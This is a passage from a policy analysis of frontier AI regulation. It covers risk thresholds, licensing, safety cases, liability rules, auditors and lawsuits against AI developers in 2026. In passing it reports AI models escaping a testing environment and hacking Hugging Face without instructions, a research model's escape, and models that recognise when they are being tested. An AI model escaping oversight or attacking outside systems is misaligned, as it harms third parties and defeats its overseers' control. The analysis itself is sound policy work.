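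The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, and for most high-risk uses the developer certifies its own compliance without an outside inspector. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 8 percent of qualified applicants over 50 and 5 percent of younger ones, and retraining cuts the gap from three percentage points to one. The developer must then decide whether a one-point gap is acceptable. It can at least measure the gap by running thousands of past applications through the tool. Makers of medical devices have long made similar judgements under international standards. But Ziosi and colleagues note that most AI risk management standards deal with narrow systems like the hiring tool and predate general-purpose models.

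Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models agree to write down their criteria for acceptable risk in advance. They define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and must be able to measure whether a model has reached each one. They must include at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, and leave a safety margin for testing errors and safeguard failures. If the risk is unacceptable, the company must not proceed, and it may have to restrict or withdraw a model already on the market. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

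Two signatories could still choose very different tiers. One might treat a model as unacceptable if it gives a novice any measurable help with a pathogen, and another only if it can guide the novice through every step. Public Citizen, Consumer Reports and other groups raised this objection in a September 2026 letter to the US Senate, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), and asked that any federal law "empower the government, not AI companies" to set safety standards. The Code's defenders can reply that a company that must state its criteria in advance can't quietly change them to fit a finished model, and that the Commission can challenge weak criteria. The Commission has been able to issue fines over these models only since August 2026, so it is unclear how forcefully it will challenge weak criteria.

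The FRONTIER Act, a US bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would define acceptable risk mitigation in the statute. The largest developers would have to hire licensed outside evaluators to judge whether they achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Trahan's office, explains that this means enough mitigation for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk.

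That test resembles CEQA's statement of overriding considerations, except that CEQA requires a California agency to adopt every feasible safeguard before weighing the benefits against the remaining harm. Under FRONTIER's definition, a model with very large expected benefits could pass even if its developer had skipped a cheap safeguard. Developers also tend to expect large benefits from their own models. In the July version, failing the test would not by itself block a release. The evaluator would have to refer a model to the commerce secretary only if it found an imminent catastrophic risk.

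### A ban on release at unreasonable risk

California came close to banning dangerous releases in 2024. Scott Wiener's bill SB 1047, a predecessor of SB 53, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. It would have required developers to write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling "critical harm", meaning mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. A developer whose assessment found such a risk would have had to fix the model or withhold it.

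An early version of the bill required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. Companies objected that nobody could give such assurance, and in August 2024 Wiener replaced the requirement with a duty of reasonable care, partly in response to suggestions from Anthropic. Critics still thought the bill unworkable. Andrew Ng, a Stanford professor and former Google executive, argued that providers of a general-purpose technology would find it very hard to know what they were supposed to do. Myrow quotes him in *California could be the first state to require standards for powerful AI*, a radio report made shortly before Governor Newsom had to decide on the bill. Nancy Pelosi also opposed it, while Elon Musk supported it.

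Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. His main objection was to the bill's scope, not to the vagueness of its standard. He wrote that a law covering only the most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. He then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report recommended transparency, outside evaluation and incident reporting. SB 53 followed exactly a year after the veto, without SB 1047's ban. SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold has the same defect that Newsom found in SB 1047, as the compute figures for Anthropic's 2026 models show.

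The first version of New York's RAISE Act contained a similar ban, which lasted a few months. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. When Governor Hochul agreed in December 2025 to sign the act without the ban, she presented it as a common standard for the two states. By then the federal government was also threatening to challenge state AI laws in court. California had dropped its ban, which gave New York a strong reason not to be the only state with one, but nobody showed that the ban would have failed.

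Ng's objection deserves more weight than the politics suggests. Courts have long applied standards of reasonableness to drivers, doctors and manufacturers, but they can compare a driver with most careful drivers. There are fewer than a dozen frontier developers, their methods change every few months, and no court has yet decided what a careful one would have done, so a developer could not get a clear answer in advance on whether it may release a model. Still, a company that has tested its model for months knows a lot about the model's dangers, and "unreasonable" gives it some guidance, while SB 53 gives none. Regulators could also narrow the term over time by publishing examples of adequate testing and safeguards.

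### Numerical limits

Aviation and nuclear power avoid some of this vagueness by using numbers, as two examples from Koessler and colleagues show. Under US aviation rules, a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and land safely should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. In Britain, the risk from a nuclear plant is unacceptable if a member of the public faces more than a 1 in 10,000 chance of death per year, and broadly acceptable if the chance is below 1 in a million. Between the two figures, the operator has to make the risk as low as reasonably practicable. This requirement works like CEQA's feasibility duty, except that CEQA sets no upper limit on risk.

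To apply such a limit to AI, a company would have to turn it into something it can test. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes the steps. Somebody first sets a tolerance, such as a maximum yearly chance of a stated disaster. Experts then work out how a model could contribute to that disaster and which test score would mean that it contributes too much. The tolerance and the test score together determine a second figure, the minimum level of safeguards needed to keep the risk within the limit once the model reaches that score.

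For example, a regulator might tolerate at most one additional successful attack on a power grid per century, or 0.01 a year. Suppose that ten criminal groups try each year and that a model's help raises each group's chance of success from 0.1 percent to 1 percent. The model then adds 10 × 0.009 = 0.09 attacks a year, nine times the limit, so the safeguards must remove about 89 percent of its help. If a hundred groups try, the model adds 0.9 attacks a year, and the safeguards must remove about 99 percent. Whether the model is safe to release therefore depends on how many groups would try, which nobody knows.

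Testing can't establish the rate of very rare failures. Under a common statistical rule, *n* independent trials without a failure give 95 percent confidence that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing that a safeguard fails less than once in a million dangerous requests would therefore take about three million attempts without a failure. Even then, the result would hold only if real attackers resembled the testers, and attackers look for whatever the testers missed.

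Aircraft makers can't fly for three billion hours to prove their figure either. They calculate it from the known failure rates of parts. If each of two independent hydraulic systems fails once in 100,000 hours, both should fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. An AI model has no comparable parts, and two safeguards may well fail together because the same trick defeats both.

Koessler and colleagues also warn that a hard limit gives a company a reason to produce a low estimate. The temptation is stronger when the estimate is close to the limit. Anthropic had a close call of this kind when one private indicator of its research speed-up fell just under the company's own threshold. Nothing suggests that Anthropic adjusted the figure, but a threshold makes small choices of method matter a great deal.

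For these reasons they recommend using risk limits indirectly for now. A company would set a risk limit, use it to choose which capabilities trigger extra safeguards, and then base its decisions mainly on those capabilities, which it can test more reliably than it can estimate risk. They still see value in writing the limit down, partly because this makes it harder for a company to decide that a risk is acceptable after seeing the estimate. Campos and colleagues add that developers already have a risk tolerance, implied by the safeguards they choose, but outsiders can't see it. No developer had stated one explicitly when they wrote in 2025.

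Both groups think regulators should ultimately set the number. An engineer can estimate the chance of an attack on a power grid, but how many such attacks a society should accept in exchange for better medicine or cheaper software is a political choice.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It doesn't need a numerical threshold. Britain began requiring one for every offshore oil installation after the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha platform, which killed 167 people. The operator has to make the argument, and a regulator looks for flaws in it.

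For an AI model, the main claim might be that it won't enable a novice to make a biological weapon. The developer would support this with narrower claims, for instance that the model fails at certain laboratory planning tasks, or that its safeguards catch requests for help with them. The developer has to give evidence for each claim and state its assumptions. *Safety Cases* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and colleagues, sorts the available arguments into four kinds: the model is unable to cause a catastrophe, outside controls would stop it, the model can be trusted not to try, or credible AI advisers vouch for it. The first is the easiest to test, but developers can no longer make it once their models become capable enough.

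A structured safety argument is a better format than an open-ended report because a reader can challenge one claim without redoing the whole assessment. For example, if a developer's argument assumes that a model behaves the same in tests as in use, a critic who shows that the model recognises tests undermines that assumption.

Safety cases can also become paperwork. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire and broke up over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The Nimrod fleet had a safety case, finished shortly before the crash. Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, found in 2009 that everyone involved had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades, and had treated the safety case as a formality. They missed the fire hazard that probably caused the crash and left more than 40 percent of the hazards they listed unresolved.

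A developer could write a safety case to justify a decision it has already made, as some NEPA critics thought officials did with their statements. The usual remedy is a reviewer who doesn't want the project to go ahead and can reject it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) accordingly treats the safety case as part of a licensing system, in which the developer would have to make its argument before it starts building the model.

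### Approval before release

In a licensing system, a developer cannot release a model until the government approves it. Every weaker standard allows a release to go ahead unless somebody finds a breach. Under licensing, an inadequate assessment would therefore delay the release, as it delays projects under NEPA, so the developer would have a reason to reduce risk early.

The United States moved towards such a system in 2026 without passing a law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to build a classified process for testing models and identifying the most capable ones, which it called "covered frontier models". Developers of these models could give the government access 30 days before release. Haug Partners' *AI Regulation in Development?* (2026), a law firm's summary, stresses that participation was voluntary and doubts that the president could compel it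 without new legislation. The order said it created no mandatory licensing.

Ten days later the Commerce Department put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which forced the company to suspend them for nearly three weeks. On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners, saying the government had asked it to limit the launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad release. Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps amount to a licence in all but name. The Democratic-leaning think tank accepts that the action over Mythos may have been justified. But it objects that the administration finished its framework for such models in August and kept it secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it treats companies alike. A president could hold back one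 company's model while approving a competitor's.

The evidence comes from two companies over about a month. OpenAI could legally have refused, but it had just seen the government take a rival's best models off the market, so its cooperation was less voluntary in practice than in law. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) calls it a serious problem that the government relies on powers designed for other purposes and gives the company no due process. LawAI wants Congress to replace those powers.

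*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills before Congress as of early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

Of the proposals, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing requirement. A developer would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent organisations would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues say that this would in effect formalise what the administration already does. Schiff argues that a company that slows down for safety on its own falls behind its competitors, as reported in MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*.

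The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before the companies release them or use them internally. Models would have to meet safety standards set by the government, and the commerce secretary could block one that looked unacceptably dangerous. The regulator could also require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, the sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, call the act a floor under state laws. Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the emergency powers would apply almost at once.

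The FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards, even in the version that Trahan revised in November. It relies on the outside evaluators and emergency orders. In the July text, the commerce secretary could suspend work on a model after a written finding of imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would lapse after 45 days and a final one after 90 unless the secretary made a fresh finding. The company could demand a quick hearing at which the government had to justify the order, and could then go to court. Anthropic has pitched a draft in which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. That would protect companies better against political pressure, but a dangerous model would stay in use while the judge decided.

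A licence that applied only at release would have missed the Hugging Face hack, because OpenAI was still testing the models internally. The SAFE AI Act covers internal use, but its evaluators would run the same sort of test that the models escaped from. Ted Lieu's AI Kill Switch Act, a response to the hack, would let the Homeland Security Department order a shutdown after an incident. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill's definition covers only systems offered to third parties and only incidents outside structured testing. The bill therefore might not apply to the hack.

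The standard complaint against licensing is that it is slow. Mark and Scher support licences for dangerous models but regard slow agency rulemaking as the biggest obstacle. An agency that took two years to write a testing rule would be regulating models that nobody uses any more. Congress could set deadlines, as it did for NEPA in 2023, but tight deadlines can also lead to rushed reviews, like the 11-day review of a uranium mine. Embedding evaluators in the companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, is more promising because they could start work before a model was finished.

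The Constitution sets further limits. American courts are very suspicious of prior restraints (government orders that stop speech before it happens), and developers could argue that a model is speech. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms behind a model and the text that people use it to write, but probably not the weights. In the nearest precedent, from the 1990s, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein challenged a rule that required a licence to export his encryption software. He won in the lower courts, but the precedent is weak because the case ended without a binding ruling.

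Even if the First Amendment applies, Mark and Scher expect courts to allow a licensing scheme that has strong procedural protections. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court set out such protections for film censorship, requiring the government to decide quickly, go to court promptly and carry the burden of proof. FRONTIER's emergency orders partly follow that model, since they have time limits and hearings and put the burden on the secretary, but the current informal system doesn't. A ban on publishing AI research would face a much harder test, because the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable danger.

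Mark and Scher also expect courts to require Congress to clearly authorise any licence, since judges now reject agencies' claims that old or vague statutes let them decide major economic questions. Congress may struggle to pass such a law while Trump is president, because he said in September that existing powers were adequate. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so if every member voted, Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

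## Which liability and enforcement rules would make an assessment matter?

A safety standard does little unless developers face consequences for breaking it. Legislators can also attach legal consequences to an assessment's contents, its omissions or the promises in it, through rules called liability hooks. They have to choose these hooks carefully, because some reward a company for making its model safer and others reward it for writing less or giving low risk estimates.

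### An invented model with a 1 percent risk

In a hypothetical case, a company's assessment finds a 1 percent chance per year that its new model will cause a disaster costing $10 billion. A fix costing $20 million a year would cut the chance to 0.2 percent. Releasing the model would earn $300 million a year.

Multiplying the chance by the cost gives an expected harm of $100 million a year without the fix and $20 million with it. The fix therefore reduces the expected harm to the public by $80 million, at a cost of $20 million. The table shows what the company would earn in a year after paying for the fix, expected damages and any delay.

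| Rule | Release without the fix | Release with the fix |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure alone | $300 million | $280 million |
| Duty to adopt feasible safeguards | Illegal | $280 million |
| Limit of 0.1 percent a year | Illegal | Illegal |
| Liability, company certain to pay | $200 million | $260 million |
| Liability, 25 percent chance of paying | $275 million | $275 million |
| Liability, 10 percent chance of paying | $290 million | $278 million |
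| One-month delay over a flaw in the assessment | $275 million | $255 million |

If the law requires only disclosure, the company can publish the 1 percent figure, skip the fix and keep the $20 million. A duty to adopt feasible safeguards would require the fix, since the company could hardly call 7 percent of its revenue unaffordable. The 0.1 percent limit blocks both versions, because even the fixed model is twice as risky as the limit allows. Blocking the fixed model removes the remaining $20 million of expected harm, but the public loses the model's value to its users. That might still be the right choice if the $10 billion stands for thousands of deaths.

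Liability makes the company pay for the harm only if the victims win and collect. The fix costs $20 million and lowers expected harm by $80 million, so it saves the company money only if the chance of having to pay is above 25 percent. The real chance could easily be lower, because the victims would have to find out which model was involved, sue in time and prove their case, and the company would need to have the money.

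The delay costs $25 million, a month's revenue, which is more than the fix costs, so the company would install the fix if that kept the release on schedule. But if a court stops the release because the assessment left out the model's electricity use, the company loses $25 million whether or not it installed the fix. The fix would be worth buying only if it lowered the chance of a delay by more than 80 percentage points.

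### False statements and broken promises

California's SB 53 and the laws modelled on it ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The ban gives a company a reason to keep its public statements consistent with its private files. If the invented company published a risk of 0.1 percent while its staff believed the risk was 1 percent, the state could seek a penalty.

The Illinois version, in the engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, excuses statements that a developer made in good faith and that were reasonable under the circumstances. Legislators could still amend that text before the governor signed the law. Honest scientists need this exception because nobody knows the true chance of a rare disaster. But if experts put the risk between 0.05 and 2 percent, a company could publish a figure near the bottom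 of the range, or call the risk "low", and a prosecutor would struggle to prove either statement false.

Securities law differs in that it also punishes omissions. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a company that sells shares to the public is liable to investors if its registration statement misstates or leaves out a material fact, and the investors don't have to prove that it meant to mislead them. This may be why Anthropic has been so blunt in its stock market filings. *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned in its filing of 10 November that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI accident.

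Companies protect themselves by listing every risk their lawyers can think of, so, as with NEPA, a serious warning can get lost among dozens of routine ones. The law also gives a claim to people who lose money on the shares but not to people the model injures.

Enforcing a company's own promises encourages it to keep them, but also to promise less. If the invented company had promised the fix in its framework and then skipped it, SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million would be a twentieth of what it saved. Only its reputation or the threat of repeated penalties would make it keep the promise.

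The US Federal Trade Commission has policed broken privacy promises since the 1990s, and its experience suggests how to get more out of such a rule. Companies learned to write privacy policies so broad that they could hardly break them. But when the Commission did catch a company, it could settle the case with a detailed order, and breaking that order cost much more than breaking the original promise. Facebook settled over its privacy promises in 2012 and agreed to pay $5 billion in 2019 for violating the order. A state attorney general who caught a developer breaking its framework could seek a similar settlement, with named tests and deadlines in place of "appropriate testing". This would only work against companies that had made promises specific enough to break.

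### Employees who know the real figure

Only an employee is likely to tell outsiders that the company's staff believed the figure was 1 percent. SB 53 lets whistleblowers sue over retaliation, and Connecticut has adopted a narrower law focused on internal reporting channels and whistleblower protection, according to Tam, in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements*.

The Illinois text, for example, protects a "covered employee", meaning one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A large developer must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the person who used it every month, and share the reports with its officers and directors every quarter.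 It must not share a report with any officer or director accused in it.

In the hypothetical case, a risk analyst who saw her 1 percent estimate become 0.1 percent in the published report could safely go to the attorney general. An engineer on another team who overheard the discussion probably isn't a covered employee and would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law. The definition also doesn't mention contractors, who do some AI model testing. These limits give a cautious company a reason to show its estimates to as few people as possible, which is bad for safety because the engineers who could reduce a risk need to know about it.

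Whistleblower rules have few other drawbacks, since they place little burden on an honest company and don't require anybody to estimate a risk. They do depend on there being something to report. If the company publishes the 1 percent figure and lawfully releases the model without the fix, an employee who thinks this reckless can report a danger, but the disclosure law does not let the attorney general order the company to install the fix.

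### The assessment as evidence

SB 53's penalties don't compensate anybody. Someone harmed by an AI model would normally have to sue for negligence and prove that the developer failed to take reasonable care. American judges often explain reasonable care with a formula from a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose. Judge Learned Hand wrote that the barge's owner had a duty to take a precaution if the burden of taking it was less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss.

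The hypothetical assessment shows that the company knew both figures the formula requires, the $20 million cost of the fix and the $80 million of expected harm it would avoid. Without that document, the victim's lawyers would have to hire experts to reconstruct the risk. Porcaro (2026) warns in *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* that judges and juries might have to decipher cutting-edge research to decide what reasonable care was.

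A new California law and a federal bill would make the assessment more valuable to a plaintiff. California's AB 316, signed in October 2025, bars a developer from arguing in its defense that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". DLA Piper (2025) notes that the developer may still present evidence about causation and foreseeability. However, an assessment that put the chance of the accident at 1 percent would make it hard to argue that the accident was unforeseeable. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would allow federal product liability suits over AI. According to Mondaq's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards For AI Systems*, a plaintiff who alleges a defective design would have to prove that a reasonable alternative was feasible. An assessment showing that the developer had considered the $20 million fix and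 rejected it would be strong evidence that one was.

A company facing such a rule can install the fix or avoid creating the document, either by not studying the fix or by having its lawyers commission the study and then claiming privilege. Writing an honest analysis can also hurt a company that made a defensible choice. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi tested how mock jurors reacted to companies that had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the deaths it would prevent. He found that even a sound analysis did not spare a company from punitive damages. Real jurors may react differently, but a corporate lawyer who read the study would probably advise against writing such an analysis.

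Congress met the same problem with dangerous roads. States had to survey their roads for hazards to get federal safety money, and they feared that crash victims would use the surveys against them. Since 1987 federal law has kept such surveys out of damages suits, and the Supreme Court upheld the rule in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003). The states can survey honestly, but a victim may be unable to use the best evidence that officials knew a junction was dangerous. An AI law could protect assessments in the same way. That would help regulators learn from candid assessments, as Selbst hopes, but it would remove most of the pressure that negligence law puts on the developer.

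### Liability without proof of carelessness

Strict liability avoids much of this difficulty. Under it, a defendant pays for the damage it causes however careful it was. American courts apply it to ultrahazardous activities such as blasting with dynamite, which can injure bystanders even if the crew takes every reasonable precaution. Porcaro wants courts to treat advanced AI the same way, and his main example is OpenAI's accidental hack of Hugging Face and other services. He cites a Reuters report that OpenAI took nearly a week to realise it was responsible, by which time Hugging Face had gone to the FBI.

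Under this rule, a low risk estimate in the file wouldn't help the developer much, because nobody has to decide whether the developer was careless. A high estimate would also do it less harm, though a frank document could still matter to a claim for punitive damages. The developer does best by estimating the risk accurately in private and installing any fix that costs less than the damages it expects the fix to prevent.

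The SAFE AI Act, the strongest current proposal in Congress, includes something like this. As Hashim and colleagues describe the discussion draft, it would hold developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Hugging Face would be a natural plaintiff, since OpenAI's models attacked it without instructions to do so. The rule's effect on deliberate misuse would depend on its wording. If a model designs a weapon at a terrorist's request, the terrorist intended that action but the developer did not.

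A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), an advocacy group focused on the dangers of AI, addresses practical obstacles to collecting damages. It would let individuals and groups sue, ban forced arbitration and liability waivers, and give victims six years to sue after discovering the injury. It would also void contracts that make a customer cover the developer's damages. All of these provisions raise the chance that a developer has to pay. In the invented case, that chance must exceed 25 percent.

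Even certain liability can fail to make a fix worthwhile if the damage exceeds the company's assets. Suppose the invented company could pay at most $2 billion before going bankrupt. The fix lowers the chance of disaster by 0.8 percentage points, so it saves the company an expected 0.008 × $2 billion = $16 million. Since the fix costs $20 million, the company would skip it even if it were sure to lose every case. It would need at least $2.5 billion at stake to justify the cost. *Postpone the AI Public Offerings Until Congress Acts*, an opinion piece in Common Dreams, argues more broadly that liability insurance and compensation funds depend on somebody being able to pay for the harm afterwards, and that nobody can pay for an existential catastrophe. Compulsory insurance would help with a $10 billion accident, but would be much less useful for one that, by Anthropic's own account, insurers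 might be unable to cover.

Strict liability, unlike negligence law, may also lead a developer to withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. The developer pays for all the harm the model does but doesn't collect all the benefit, since users keep much of it. This is a reason for caution about applying strict liability to ordinary AI products, but a weaker one for a model that could help somebody make a weapon.

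### Shields for certified developers

Some proposals reduce a developer's liability if it meets certain conditions. The RISE Act, Senator Cynthia Lummis's 2025 bill on AI tools for professionals, offers protection from lawsuits to developers that publish documents about their training data and testing methods. California's SB 813 originally proposed something similar, with outside certification as the condition. The law firm Pillsbury advised companies in 2025 to consider whether a certificate would give them a defence in court.

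The effect of a shield depends almost entirely on what the developer must do to earn it. Suppose the invented company starts with a 50 percent chance of having to pay. It expects to earn $250 million without the fix and $270 million with it, so it installs the fix. Now suppose any company can cut that chance to 10 percent by filing the right documents and getting a certificate. The company then expects to earn $290 million without the fix and $278 million with it, so it drops the fix. If the certifier instead grants the certificate only to companies that install the fix, the company expects to earn $250 million with neither and $278 million with both. The gain from installing the fix rises from $20 million to $28 million. The presumption of reasonable care in Colorado's repealed act was closer to a certificate for filing the right documents.

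California ended up with a much weaker rule. The enacted text, reproduced on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a suit over harm from an AI system. A developer can use a good audit in its defense, but the victim can still argue to the jury that an audit was superficial. Failing to meet one of the standards doesn't by itself make the developer liable. Because the scheme is voluntary, developers may join mainly for the help it gives them in court.

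The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reached a similar view in its comments on OpenAI's blueprint for a federal law. The plan would require the government to evaluate a model before release, but the government could not block the release, and the developer could go ahead if the evaluation missed its deadline. The institute saw liability for severe harm, with no blanket safe harbour, as the backstop for the rest of the plan. A general liability shield would remove the only part of the plan that could cost a developer much.

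### Low estimates and the auditor

The invented company has a strong motive to lower its risk estimate. With a limit of 0.1 percent, its fixed model is illegal at 0.2 percent and earns $280 million a year at 0.09 percent. Without lying, the staff could lower the estimate by assuming that fewer criminals will try to misuse the model or that the safeguards will fail less often, and each assumption might be defensible on its own.

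Negligence law also rewards a low risk estimate, but less abruptly. Suppose the fix removes 80 percent of the risk. Its expected saving is then 0.8 × the estimated risk × $10 billion, which equals the $20 million cost when the estimated risk is 0.25 percent. With the same actual chance of disaster, a company that skipped the fix would look careless if it had written down 1 percent, but reasonable under the formula if it had written down 0.2 percent.

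An outside auditor can make this harder, depending on what it must check, who chooses it and what follows from its findings. The engrossed Illinois text sets terms for yearly audits starting in 2028. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, though the developer may require it to read them on site and restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

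The auditor judges whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks and reports. That section requires the company to follow its own framework and bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An auditor who found an estimate of 1 percent in the internal file and 0.1 percent in the public report could therefore treat the difference as a violation. If the company had written 0.1 percent in both places, the auditor would have no clear duty to redo the estimate. The auditor could object only if the company had departed from a method its framework required.

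A fixed fee doesn't remove the conflict of interest, because the developer still picks the auditor and can pick a gentler one the next year. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested how much this matters in a two-year experiment on industrial plants in Gujarat, India. Plants there normally hired and paid their own pollution auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of plants, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had a second team recheck some readings. Those auditors reported more truthfully, and the plants then cut their pollution.

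The experiment is the best evidence available on auditors and estimates near a limit, but it concerned smoke and waste water, which a second team can measure again. A second team can't remeasure a 0.2 percent chance of a disaster that hasn't happened, but it could repeat the tests behind the estimate and challenge its assumptions, much as METR did with Anthropic's private figures on research speed.

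Illinois could copy much of the Gujarat design without a new tax. The engrossed text already makes large developers share the cost of administering the act. The state could add the auditors' fees to those costs and choose the auditors itself. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with about five frontier companies to cover, the government might do the assessments faster and more independently than a private industry that doesn't yet exist.

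Other schemes let developers choose their auditors. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Anthropic's draft federal bill would require evaluators to register with the Commerce Department and report any imminent risk of the most serious kinds within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). CIO Dive reports that California has until 2028 to write criteria for recognised auditors, and that the companion law AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors with standards for their independence.

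An accurate audit also needs to have consequences. In the invented case, the company gains $280 million a year from a false estimate of 0.09 percent. If exposure leads only to a fine of $1 million or $3 million, the company won't be discouraged much from giving a false estimate, even if the auditor always finds the truth. If a corrected estimate stops the release, the company gains only a little time from the false one. If the audit reaches a victim's lawyers, it can raise the chance that the company will have to pay. But the Illinois text gives a victim only the redacted public copy, and the state's copy may also be redacted.

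### Outsiders in court

Only the attorneys general can enforce the three states' frontier laws. This protects developers from nuisance suits under those laws, but it also makes enforcement depend on the priorities and budget of one office in each state. People have started to look for other routes to enforcement.

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. According to Athrappully, they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its current best. They are suing under section 17200 of California's business code, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. They argue that the companies have violated the state's public policy of promoting the safe development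 of frontier AI, as well as its policies against public nuisances and unauthorised access to computers.

Section 17200 has long let private plaintiffs sue over breaches of other laws that give them no right to sue, so it is an obvious way around SB 53's limits. Since 2004, private plaintiffs have had to show that they lost money or property. The Associated Press' *Advocacy Groups Sue AI Giants to Freeze New Models* (2026) reports that the groups claim they had to divert resources from other planned work to deal with the threat from AI. California's Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2023 from an association of doctors whose staff had spent time responding to an insurer's policy, so the groups may be able to sue. Private plaintiffs can't win damages under the section, but they can win an injunction.

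The rest of the case looks much harder. California judges can decline to grant relief under section 17200 if it would require them to make complex economic policy, and a freeze on an industry is an extreme example. The companies can also argue that the legislature chose disclosure in SB 53 after the governor vetoed a ban on dangerous releases. The judge would also need a way to tell whether a new model was "more capable" than the last, and a San Francisco court has no inspectors to check. The founder of the Irreplaceable Education Fund has acknowledged that a pause must define which work stops, how somebody will verify compliance and what the penalty for a violation will be, and that this requires government inspectors, according to UA.News' *US lawsuit seeks to halt development of new AI models*.

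The plaintiffs built much of their complaint from the defendants' own warnings, including Anthropic's statement about insurance. If they win, executives at other companies will have a reason to stop giving such warnings, except where securities law makes silence riskier. The incidents in the complaint give the companies less of an excuse to stop, since the July hack would still have happened if they had disclosed nothing.

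State governments have made narrower demands. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026 over what it called deceptive claims about ChatGPT's safety, and in September it asked the judge to bar the company from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states sued OpenAI in October, alleging that ChatGPT had coached users to harm themselves or others. They want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure they are aligned with human values, according to the Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*. Florida's request was still pending in mid-November. In response, OpenAI pointed to its September training pause, which followed a research model's escape.

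Under NEPA, a judge can cancel an approval over a gap in the study, which gives outsiders a power that none of these plaintiffs has. Courts have never made cancellation automatic. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court held that judges must not presume that a NEPA violation justifies an injunction and must weigh the harm on each side. When a judge does cancel an approval, the length of the delay depends on the gaps that opponents found, not on how dangerous the project is.

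A law that let outsiders delay an AI release over a defective assessment would work the same way. The hypothetical company, facing a loss of $25 million a month, would readily pay for a longer assessment to protect itself. It would pay for the $20 million fix only if it thought that opponents sued mainly over safety. The threat of delay would be most useful to a group that cared about the risk and would drop its suit in exchange for the fix, as some NEPA plaintiffs did in exchange for better designs. A competitor could also use the threat to delay a rival's model.

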